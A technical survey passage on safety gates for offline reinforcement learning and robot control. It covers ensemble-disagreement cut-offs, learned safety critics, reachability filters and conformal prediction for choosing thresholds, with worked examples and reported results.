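In offline reinforcement learning, an agent has to learn a policy from a fixed set of recorded experience, without trying anything out. One approach is to learn a model of the environment from the records and then train the policy inside that model. The danger is that the policy will learn to seek out situations where the model wrongly predicts high rewards. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, addressed this with an ensemble gate that operates inside the simulation:

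1. They train four networks on the recorded data to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. For any state $s$ and action $a$, they calculate the largest distance between two of the predictions:
$$
\mathrm{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j} \big\lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a) \big\rVert_2 .
$$
3. They calculate this discrepancy for every state and action in the dataset, and set a threshold at the mean plus $\beta$ standard deviations. A pair above the threshold counts as unknown.
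4. They build a pessimistic simulator. A known pair leads to the predicted next state and earns the usual reward. An unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step.
5. They train the policy in this simulator.

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and $\kappa = 1$, entering HALT gives a total discounted reward of −100, equal in size to what the agent could earn from a perfect run with a reward of 1 at every step. In their implementation, Kidambi and colleagues end the simulated run at the first unknown pair and assign a large negative reward. The gate operates only during training. When the finished policy runs in the real environment, nothing stops it from taking an unknown action, but it has learned to avoid the actions that led to HALT.

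Kidambi and colleagues prove that an idealised version limits overconfidence. It assumes a detector that marks a pair as known only if the predicted distribution of next states is guaranteed to be within a total variation distance $\alpha$ of the true one. (This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event.) If the distribution of starting states is also known exactly and rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the simulator overestimates a policy's long-term reward by at most

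$$
\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha .
$$

Because the denominator is squared, $\alpha$ must be very small for the limit to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, an $\alpha$ of 0.01 allows an overestimate of 198, although long-term reward ranges only from −100 to 100. Reducing the limit to about 2 requires an $\alpha$ of 0.0001. The ensemble provides no such guarantee for any $\alpha$, because four networks with the same error would agree, and the badly predicted pair would be marked as known.

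The method still worked well in practice. On four simulated walking and running tasks with five datasets each, it had the highest average score in 12 of the 20 combinations, while the next best method led in five. Kidambi and colleagues also varied the threshold for a one-legged hopping robot. The table gives thresholds as multiples of the largest discrepancy found anywhere in the recorded data, and compares the policy's total reward in the simulator with its total reward in the real environment. (The "real" environment here is a physics simulation that the learned models try to imitate.)

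| Threshold | Reward in the learned simulator | Reward in the real environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No gate | 3,656 | 2,810 |

Without a gate, the simulator overestimated the policy's reward by about 30%. With the strictest threshold, it underestimated the reward, but the resulting policy was the worst of the six because so many simulated runs ended early that the policy had little to learn from. The best policy came from a threshold near the largest discrepancy in the data. A user with only recorded data might have trouble finding that threshold, since Kidambi and colleagues chose the method's settings by running policies in the real environment.

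### Hard cut-offs and growing penalties

MOReL treats two unknown actions alike, however much the models disagree about each. The main alternative is to subtract a penalty that grows with the uncertainty $u$, so that the policy trains on the reward

$$
\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).
$$

MOPO, which appeared in the same year as MOReL, uses a penalty with no sudden jump, which makes training easier. Kidambi and colleagues report that strict cut-offs can make training slow or noisy, because a small change in the policy may end a simulated run that used to continue.

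The disadvantage is that a high enough predicted reward can outweigh any penalty. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a disagreement of 4 lowers an action's reward by 2 points, so the policy will still prefer the action if its predicted reward is more than 2 points higher than the alternative's. This prediction may be unreliable where the models are. With a hard cut-off, the policy loses all later rewards as soon as it crosses the threshold, however promising the action looks.

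MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6 on 12 standard datasets, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. MOPO did better on all four datasets for a running robot called HalfCheetah, and MOReL did better on the other eight. This is weak evidence about cut-offs in general, because the MOPO scores came from a separate paper and the methods also differ in how they measure uncertainty.

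### UNISafe: counting disagreement as a failure

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use a hard cut-off in a gate that runs while the robot is acting. Their system, UNISafe, relies on a world model, a learned simulator that compresses camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how each action changes it. An earlier filter of this kind, LatentSafe, learned which actions lead to failure from trajectories generated by its world model, which researchers call imagined trajectories. LatentSafe works badly when the world model mispredicts what a dangerous action would do.

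Seo and colleagues give the example of a simulated car whose training data never include it entering a forbidden area. When the world model predicts what would happen if the car drove in, the imagined car jumps to a safe position elsewhere. That position is familiar, so a gate that scored only the predicted state would not flag it. The transition, meaning the combination of the current state and the action, is unusual, so UNISafe measures disagreement about what follows from that combination.

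The test results support this choice. Seo and colleagues trained filters for the car on 1,000 safe trajectories, none of which entered the forbidden area, and compared the filters' classifications with an exact calculation of which states were safe. The filter that used a density model of latent states alone classed 44% of unsafe states as safe. The share was 12% with a density model of states and actions together, and 5% with UNISafe's disagreement score.

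To calculate the score, UNISafe uses an ensemble of 5 or 10 small networks, separate from the world model. Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next latent state, with a mean and a variance. The variance represents randomness that more data would not remove. UNISafe combines the predictions using the Jensen-Rényi divergence:

$$
D(z,a) = H_2\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat f_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H_2\big(\hat f_k\big), \qquad H_2(p) = -\log \int p(x)^2\,dx .
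$$

Here $\hat f_k$ is the distribution that network $k$ predicts for latent state $z$ and action $a$, and $H_2$ is the quadratic Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the spread of all the predictions pooled together, and the second is the average spread of the individual predictions. If all the networks predict the same distribution, the difference is zero, however noisy that distribution is.

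For two one-dimensional predictions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $\Delta$ apart, the formula reduces to

$$
D = \log 2 - \log\!\left(1 + e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}\right).
$$

If the means are 2 units apart and each network predicts a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is 0.38. If each predicts a standard deviation of 10, the divergence is only 0.005, because a gap of 2 units is small compared with the expected noise. The variance of the means is the same in both cases, so a score that used only that variance could block actions just because their results are random.

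UNISafe then adds high disagreement to its definition of failure. Let $\ell(z)$ be a learned safety margin that is negative in known failures, such as a fallen block, and let $u$ be the disagreement about the transition that led to the current state. The new margin is

$$
\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\big\{\, \ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u) \,\big\},
$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant that sets the scale. The margin is negative if the robot is in a known failure or if $u$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ using held-out trajectories, so that familiar transitions rarely exceed it. They then train a value function $V$ on imagined trajectories. Leaving out discounting, it satisfies

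$$
V(z,u) = \min\Big\{\, \tilde\ell(z,u),\; \max_{a} V(z',u') \,\Big\},
$$

where $z'$ and $u'$ are the latent state and disagreement that follow action $a$. Like a Lyapunov density model, the value function accounts for dead ends. It is negative wherever the robot will eventually have to enter either a known failure or a region of high disagreement, whatever it does. If the proposed action leads to a state whose value is too low, UNISafe substitutes the action that keeps $V$ as high as possible.

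#### Results in simulation and on a robot arm

In a second test with the simulated car, the training data included 50 random trajectories, some of which hit an obstacle. LatentSafe, which considers only known failures, classed 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions with the car heading towards the obstacle, LatentSafe kept it safe in 63% of runs and UNISafe in 82%. With 500 or more random trajectories, the two filters were equally accurate, as one would expect if disagreement mainly compensates for missing data.

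The car experiments also needed an exception, because driving out of the area covered by the data was safe but unfamiliar, and UNISafe would have learned to avoid it. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the disagreement penalty there. This works only if the designer knows in advance which unfamiliar regions are safe.

In a harder task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows results for the same policy with different filters, over 1,000 random starting positions. "Unfinished" runs reached the time limit without succeeding or failing. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

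| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe with variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe with Jensen-Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The variance score led to slightly fewer failures than the Jensen-Rényi divergence, but it blocked so many actions that the robot succeeded less often than with no filter. The divergence halved the failure rate and raised the success rate. Even so, one run in five failed, and UNISafe replaced more than a third of the policy's actions.

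Seo and colleagues also used the block task to compare a hard gate with a growing penalty. They trained a policy offline with a penalty of 0.5 times the same disagreement score, and it failed in 63% of runs. Adding the UNISafe filter to this policy reduced failures to 26%. In a version with varied block sizes, weights and friction, failures fell from 95% to 36%. Many of the avoided failures became unfinished runs, which rose from 1% to 33% on the standard task and from none to 23% on the varied version. The filter also learned from failure labels and had its own recovery policy, so the hard gate may not account for the whole improvement.

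The hardware test used a real robot arm playing Jenga, in which the player removes a block from a tower without toppling it. The training data had 720 trajectories, 90 of which were failures. Seo and colleagues took 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower and replayed them through each filter. The tower fell in 82% of attempts with LatentSafe and 8% with UNISafe. Every sequence should have been stopped, so these figures do not measure how often UNISafe would block a successful player. In a separate demonstration, a person controlling the arm could tilt and extract blocks with the filter on.

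Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the world model can be wrong even about transitions that the ensemble classifies as familiar. They also note that an ensemble separate from the world model may not reflect the world model's uncertainty.

### Imagined trajectories that drift back to familiar states

Berger and colleagues tested whether disagreement remains informative when a world model predicts many steps ahead. They used the recurrent design from Dreamer, a widely used reinforcement learning system, which is also the design of UNISafe's world model. They ran experiments on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker move. For each task, they trained the system with five different random seeds, for a million steps each. They repeated the experiments with a second version of the world model, which represents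 part of the latent state as discrete categories.

Berger and colleagues used an ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state and measured how much the predicted distributions differed. For each training run, they collected 50-step trajectories from 1,000 random starting states. They picked the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starting points and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones, then generated ten new 50-step trajectories from each.

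To measure the true error, they trained a decoder to reconstruct body-part positions from the latent state. They then ran the imagined actions in the physics simulator and compared the real positions with the imagined ones. When the trajectory began from a familiar starting point, disagreement stayed low throughout while the error grew. When it began from an unfamiliar one, disagreement started high but quickly fell to the familiar level, and the error kept growing. A gate that checked disagreement late in the trajectory would have detected nothing unusual in either case.

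The decoder probably didn't cause the errors. When the world model received a new camera image before each prediction, the same decoder gave accurate positions from familiar starting points, and the initially large errors from unfamiliar ones shrank. The errors built up only when the model continued from its own predictions.

Berger and colleagues suggest that imagined trajectories drift towards regions of the latent space that the training data cover well. In two-dimensional plots of the best training run for each task, trajectories from unfamiliar starting points joined the paths that the model had learned from common behaviour. They also plotted an ensemble that predicts physical positions and speeds directly, without a latent state. Its trajectories from unfamiliar starting points became unstable and its disagreement stayed high, so the problem was easy to detect. They describe the plots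 as qualitative observations, not definitive findings, and the measurements of error and disagreement do not depend on the plots.

The drift produces a shared error even if every network in the ensemble is accurate. Suppose a walking robot has stumbled, but the world model predicts that it has regained its stride. All five networks were trained on many examples of what follows a normal stride, so their predictions of the next step agree, and would be correct if the robot were still walking. But all five start from the same wrong state, so comparing their predictions cannot reveal the error.

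The world model also consistently predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator, over 5,000 trajectories per setting. This is probably because the well-covered regions mostly contain the successful behaviour of a trained policy, so predictions that drift towards them overestimate the reward. A policy trained on these predictions could learn to rely on rewards that do not exist, and the disagreement score would give little warning.

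UNISafe is partly protected from this problem. While the robot is acting, the filter predicts one step ahead from a state just updated with a camera image, and Berger and colleagues found that such predictions were mostly accurate. But its value function is trained on imagined trajectories of up to 20 steps for the car and 30 for the robot arm. Because the value function keeps the lowest margin along a trajectory, one early step with high disagreement counts against an action even if the disagreement then disappears. This does not help with trajectories from familiar starting points, where disagreement never rises. Berger and colleagues did not test UNISafe itself, so it is unclear how much the drift affects its decisions. They suspect the drift comes from how these world models represent states, in which case a better disagreement score would not be enough to fix it.

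### An ensemble gate with little effect

Wang and colleagues tried adding an ensemble gate to DOSER, their method for offline reinforcement learning. DOSER uses a learned dynamics model to predict where an unfamiliar action leads. It encourages the action, rather than penalising it, if the predicted next state is familiar and at least as valuable as the one the best familiar action would lead to. A wrong prediction could make a harmful action look beneficial.

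The gate was meant to catch such predictions. Wang and colleagues trained five dynamics models and calculated the variance of their predicted next states. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the variances in the recorded data and treated any unfamiliar action above it as harmful. They tested this only on HalfCheetah tasks, where the gate filtered out fewer than 5% of actions and did not noticeably improve performance.

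Wang and colleagues offer two explanations: the original dynamics model may already have been accurate enough for moderately unfamiliar actions, or five models may have been too few to capture the uncertainty. The models may also have shared errors, which adding more models of the same kind would not fix. Measuring the true error of the predictions that passed the gate would help distinguish these explanations, but they report only the resulting performance and the share of actions filtered out. In another experiment, they replaced the dynamics model with versions from early in its training, and performance fell, so accurate predictions do matter to DOSER. A gate might have been more useful with those weaker models, because they would have made more errors.

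## Learned critics: predicting failure before it happens

Density models and ensembles estimate whether a situation is familiar or predictable, but an agent can crash in a situation that is both. If developers have examples of failure, they can train a gate to estimate danger directly. The gate uses a safety critic, a learned function that takes a state and a proposed action and predicts whether the agent will later fail, or how close it will come to failing. The name comes from actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, evaluates them.

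A person or a simple program can usually tell that a robot has fallen over or dropped something. It is harder to tell which earlier action made the failure likely, but a gate must block that action to prevent the failure.

### How a late failure raises the risk of an early action

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a critic $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the discounted probability of future failure. Let $I(s)$ be 1 if $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. The update is

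$$
Q(s,a) \leftarrow I(s) + \big(1 - I(s)\big)\, \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big],
$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the policy takes there, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In a failure state, the risk is 1 and the episode ends. Elsewhere, it is $\gamma$ times the average risk at the next step.

Suppose a robot pushes a glass towards the edge of a table, and the third push knocks it off. The policy always pushes, all the estimates start at 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.7, the default in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments. Each round below updates every estimate using the previous round's values.

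| Round | First push | Second push | Third push | Glass on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.343 | 0.49 | 0.7 | 1 |

Only the final state has a failure label, and each round carries the label's effect one step further back. With the default threshold of 0.1, the gate eventually blocks the first push.

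The estimate depends on what the policy does next. If the policy stops four times out of five after the first push, the average risk at the second step is 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.098. The risk of the first push then falls to about 0.07, so the gate now accepts it.

Discounting also limits how far ahead the gate can predict failure. If an action is certain to lead to failure in six steps, its risk is 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, and the gate blocks it. At seven steps, the risk is about 0.08 and the gate accepts the action. The gate can still block a later action, but by then the failure may be unavoidable.

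### SQRL: learning about danger before the real task

Srinivasan and colleagues' method, Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL), has two phases. In pre-training, the agent practises an easier task in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator, and learns both a policy and a critic. In fine-tuning, it learns a harder task with the critic as its gate:

1. The agent samples several actions from its policy.
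2. It discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold.
3. It samples one of the remaining actions, favouring those to which the policy gives a higher probability.
4. If no action remains, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. (A related method, Recovery RL, instead hands control to a separate recovery policy.)

Fine-tuning also penalises the policy for proposing actions that the critic rates as risky, so the policy learns to produce proposals that pass.

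Early in pre-training, the agent fails often, so a careful action may look dangerous to the critic because a reckless one followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on recent episodes collected with the gate switched on. When they calculate the update, however, they sample the next action from the policy without the gate, because the early critic would reject most safe actions.

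SQRL was tested on three simulated problems. In the first, an agent could reach its goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by taking a longer way round. It fell in only 1% of the time during fine-tuning. In the second, a four-legged robot practised running at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, a third as often as a robot trained without the critic. In the third, a robot hand learned to rotate a cube further than it had in pre-training. With SQRL, it dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but the method without a critic did better at the task.

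In the lava problem, the agent took the long way round when the threshold was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the gate keeps the discounted failure probability below the threshold, but the proof assumes that the critic is exact and that the pre-training data cover every state and action in fine-tuning. They don't make these assumptions in the experiments. The second is especially hard to meet, because fine-tuning is meant to teach new behaviour. A robot running at 0.4 metres per second may well get into positions that it never reached at 0.3.

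### Conservative critics: overestimating risk on purpose

A critic is most likely to be wrong about actions missing from its data, and underestimating their risk leads to false accepts. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic to overestimate risk. The method has no separate pre-training phase, so the critic has to learn while the agent is already exploring.

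The training objective is

$$
\min_Q\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\; a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big],
$$

where $D$ is the recorded data, $\pi$ is the current policy and $y$ is the target from an ordinary critic update. The last term fits the critic to that target. The terms in the large brackets lower the estimated risk of recorded actions and raise the estimated risk of actions the current policy would take. If the policy proposes the same actions as those in the data, the two effects cancel out. If it proposes a new action, only the increase applies.

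When the agent acts, it samples an action and carries it out if the critic's estimate is no higher than a threshold $\epsilon$. Otherwise, it samples again, up to 100 times. If every sample fails, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk even though that action is above the threshold. The threshold changes during training:

$$
\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\big(\chi - \hat V\big),
$$

where $\chi$ is the highest acceptable probability of failure per episode and $\hat V$ is the failure rate in the previous batch of episodes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\chi = 0.03$ and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If more than 3% of recent episodes ended in failure, the threshold is negative and no probability can meet it, so the gate never truly opens and the agent always falls back on its least risky sample.

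Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how much the policy can change in each update, so that data from the old policy remain relevant to the new one. They prove an upper limit on the new policy's failure probability, which includes the term

$$
\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.
$$

Here $\delta$ is the limit on policy change, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in risk, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action. With the paper's settings of $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this term is 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$, so the result is informative only if $\epsilon_C$ is tiny or the critic overestimates risk by enough to offset the term.

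The experiments are stronger evidence. On five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and teaching a four-legged robot to walk, the method reduced failure rates during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. A critic built from an ensemble of 20 networks also eventually brought failures close to zero, but the conservative critic did so much earlier.

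Failures still occurred when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the acceptable probability of failure to zero. They attribute this mainly to errors in the critic early in training. Some failures are also unavoidable because the agent can get failure labels only by failing. SQRL needs failures too, but they can happen in a simulator first.

### Reachability critics: keeping the worst future margin

A critic can predict a safety margin instead of a probability. UNISafe's value function predicts the smallest safety margin the agent will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on, and a negative value means that the agent can no longer avoid failure. The approach comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory.

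Suppose the glass starts 25 cm from the edge and each push moves it 10 cm. If the robot can stop after any push, the reachability critic accepts the first two pushes, which would leave the glass 15 cm and then 5 cm from the edge, and blocks only the third. SQRL's critic blocked all three because its prediction was based on the policy continuing to push. The reachability gate interferes less, but it works only if the fallback can stop in time.

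*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses this approach in LatentSafe, the filter that UNISafe later extended. A classifier learns to recognise latent states in which a failure is visible, and its output serves as the margin. A critic and a safety policy then learn from imagined trajectories, without further real-world failures. The safety policy takes over whenever a proposed action would lead to a value that is too low.

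In one simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red blocks without toppling either. A recorded sequence of bad actions toppled them by step 28. The failure classifier detected the problem only at the end, but the critic's value turned negative by step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

Nakamura and colleagues also trained an SQRL-style critic inside the same world model, with the same failure classifier, and compared the filters from 50 starting positions.

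| Filter | Success | Red block toppled | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| LatentSafe | 80% | 20% | 0% |

With the stricter threshold, SQRL toppled a block in 11 runs and LatentSafe in 10, so they were about equally safe. But SQRL stopped the robot from finishing most runs. Its sensitivity to the threshold would make it hard to tune on a robot where failures are expensive.

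A physical robot arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. One policy was trained on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed, so its training data contained no spills. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four only one sweet fell out. The filter made no noticeable difference to a policy trained on good demonstrations, which dropped one sweet in 15 attempts both with and without it.

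The critic's accuracy also depends on the world model's training data. Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model for a simulated car only on driving straight and turning left, and the filter then classed positions as unsafe if avoiding the obstacle required a right turn. Missing data caused false blocks here but false accepts in Seo and colleagues' forbidden-area example.

### Training on one policy and scoring another

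LatentSafe's critic learns from the actions of the safety policy but must score the actions of a separate task policy. A policy trained only to avoid spills may never pick up the bag, so the critic's data may contain few examples of lifting. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) identify this mismatch and address it by taking half of the critic's training data from each policy.

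Their filter, LatentCBF, makes smaller corrections than a full switch to the safety policy. It considers thousands of candidate actions and chooses the one closest to the task policy's proposal that satisfies

$$
Q(z,a) - \epsilon \;\ge\; \alpha \Big( Q\big(z, \pi_{\text{safe}}(z)\big) - \epsilon \Big),
$$

where $Q$ is now a safety margin, so higher is better, $z$ is the latent state, and $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety policy. If the safest action has a margin of 0.40, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, an acceptable action needs a margin of at least about 0.35. The critic therefore has to rank many actions that the safety policy would never take.

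In one test, the robot arm held the open bag by its closed end and carried out a fixed, unsafe lifting motion. Without a filter, it always spilled the sweets. With a critic trained only on the safety policy's data, the filter's corrections were erratic and 20% of trials ended in a spill. With a critic trained on data from both policies, spills were less frequent, and the filter made the arm slide the bag along the table instead of lifting it.

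Another test used a learned task policy that sometimes grasped the bag badly, with 60 trials for each filter. Without a filter, the policy succeeded in 38% of trials and spilled in the rest. A filter that switched fully to the safety policy prevented every spill, but the success rate stayed at 38% because the robot stalled. LatentCBF also prevented every spill and succeeded in 80% of trials. Both filters used a critic trained on data from both policies, so the improvement comes from LatentCBF's gentler corrections. The evidence that mixing the data helps comes from the test with the fixed lifting motion.

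Mixing the data works only if the task policy exists before the critic's training begins. Nakamura and colleagues assume that the policy stays the same throughout. If developers later retrain it, the new policy may propose actions that neither of the old policies took, which would bring back the mismatch.

### Consistent but wrong

Most safety critics learn partly from their own predictions. In SQRL, a slightly older copy of the critic evaluates the next step to provide the training target for the current one. A single failure can therefore change the predictions for many earlier actions, but the critic's errors spread back in the same way.

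In the glass example, suppose the data contain the first two pushes but not the third, so the network has to extrapolate the third push's risk. If it outputs 0.05, the update gives the second push a risk of 0.035 and the first about 0.025, all below the threshold of 0.1. The correct values are 0.7 for the third push, 0.49 for the second and 0.343 for the first. The training error is still zero, because the estimates satisfy the update exactly for every recorded transition.

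Reachability critics are also biased toward underestimating risk, because their update uses the highest estimated value among the available actions. Suppose every action in some state has a true margin of −0.1, and the network's errors range from −0.2 to 0.2. If there are many actions, the highest estimate will probably be close to 0.1. The critic will then treat the state as escapable, and the error will spread to its estimates for earlier states. Deliberately overestimating risk, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method does, counteracts such errors but causes more false blocks.

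A low training error therefore doesn't show that a critic is accurate. A better test is to run complete episodes and compare the risk the critic predicted at early steps with what eventually happened.

### When the representation omits the danger

A critic whose only input is a world model's latent state can't distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one if both have the same latent state. The gate will then give the same result for both, however well developers train the critic.

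Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, propose measuring this problem by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe transitions that are in a cell with at least one hazardous transition. If 440 of 1,000 safe transitions are in such cells, the overlap is 0.44. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse all 440 to refuse every recorded hazard. A trained classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell, but it cannot separate situations with identical latent states.

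One study tested three designs for a safety filter in a simulated maze. A planner steered a ball to a goal, and a block stood in a random position in each episode. The encoders received the ball's position and speed, along with camera images that showed the block. In the first design, the filter used the latent state of an ordinary world model. In the second, the world model was also trained on safety labels. In the third, the filter had its own encoder, trained only on safety labels.

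Mootz and colleagues set each filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2% of hazardous actions. They also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

| Latent state used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards due to the block accepted | Scene pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
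| Ordinary world model | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| World model with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 12% | 10% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 3% | 86% |

The ordinary world model had dropped almost all information about the block, so moving it changed the latent state by only about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between different pairs of scenes. World models learn to predict their own next latent state, and an encoder can make that easy by leaving out things that matter for safety. The filter still met its overall target of 2% because it caught the more common collisions with walls. A gate can therefore have a low average error rate even if it cannot detect one kind of hazard at all.

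False blocks also affected the planner's success rate. In episodes where the goal was reachable, the planner succeeded 72% of the time both with no filter and with the separate encoder, but only 39% and 32% of the time with the other two designs. It hit walls in 6% of episodes with the separate encoder, 1% or less with the other two designs, and 37% with no filter. These results come from one maze and one world model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

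### Two systems from 2026

In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) built a critic for robot policies that learn by imitation. For each task, they ran the policy about 500 times in a visual simulator reconstructed from photographs. They shifted objects and added noise, and about 40% of the runs failed. At each step, a small network combined scores for whether the object was visible, recognisable and in a good position to grasp. The critic learned to predict the lowest combined score over the rest of the run. Because Ahmed and Begum calculated these labels from complete runs, the critic did not have to learn from its own predictions.

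If the critic's value for a proposed action is negative, TAIL-Safe repeatedly adjusts the action in the direction that increases the value fastest. On a physical robot, this raised the success rate from 20–25% to 100% on two tasks, picking up a sweet and moving one to a bowl, with 50 trials per condition. An ensemble of five policies was nearly useless as a failure detector (AUROC 0.525) because the policies tended to choose the same wrong action.

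The perfect success rate applies to objects moved by at most 5 cm and rotated by at most 30 degrees. Outside that range, adjusting an action to raise the critic's value could lead the robot to choose an action whose value the critic overestimates. The critic predicts failures of only one fixed policy. In addition, 8% of the grasps that failed on the physical robot were successes in the simulator.

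*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) screens instructions and actions for robots controlled by general-purpose AI models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Such a planner can choose a collision-free path and still put a phone in a bowl of water. LEASH uses a decision model, which answers a fixed question with a score instead of writing text. From the camera images and a written safety policy, the model scores the user's instruction, each proposed action, and each monitored operation that may be irreversible, such as pouring or opening the gripper. Each score has to exceed a threshold. If the instruction is rejected, the task ends. If an action is rejected, the planner proposes another.

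The decision model uses general knowledge about what is dangerous, so it can recognise hazards without first observing this robot fail. Unlike the other critics in this section, it does not calculate risk by passing failures back through the robot's experience.

Zhu and colleagues tested six AI models on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with a physical robot. Without LEASH, harm rates ranged from 9% to 77%, including potential harm such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. LEASH lowered the rate for every model, and four caused no harm on the physical robot. The planner also reads the safety policy, so some of the improvement may come from better proposals rather than the gates.

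## Conformal prediction: choosing the threshold

Density scores, ensemble disagreement and safety critics all need a threshold, and a badly chosen one can make a good score useless. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing the threshold. It takes the scores that another component gave to held-out examples and returns a threshold with a known error rate, provided that new cases resemble those examples in a specific sense. It does not detect incompetence by itself, so if the score is unrelated to danger, the threshold will still have the known error rate but the gate will be useless.

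### The split-conformal threshold

Suppose a score rises with danger, and a developer has 99 scores from situations where the policy behaved acceptably. She wants the gate to block at most 5% of new situations of this kind. The standard procedure, called split conformal prediction, sorts the $n$ held-out scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position

$$
k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil ,
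$$

where $\alpha$ is the error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. "Split" means that the developer keeps these examples separate from the ones that trained the score, since a network may score its own training examples too favourably.

The proof only involves counting where the new score ranks among the 99 old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new situation from the others and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It falls at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is 95 or lower, which has a probability of 95%. Ties can only raise this probability. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) emphasises that the guarantee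 holds for small samples and for models that fit the data very badly.

A 5% error rate requires at least 19 scores, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the largest score. With 18, the formula sets the threshold at the 19th smallest score, which does not exist, so the gate would have to accept everything.

The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected, but she has only one. With 19 independent scores, there is a 14% chance that the gate will block more than 10% of acceptable situations because even the largest score is too low. With 99 scores, the chance of blocking that many is about 2.5%.

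### Exchangeability and whole trajectories

The counting argument assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same scores is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a fixed collection, even though each draw affects the next.

The steps of a single robot run are usually not exchangeable. If the robot's grip slowly loosens, the scores will tend to rise, so the last score is more likely than the others to be the highest. A per-step error rate can also be misleading. If a gate blocks 1% of acceptable steps and the steps are independent, it will interrupt 63% of acceptable runs that last 100 steps.

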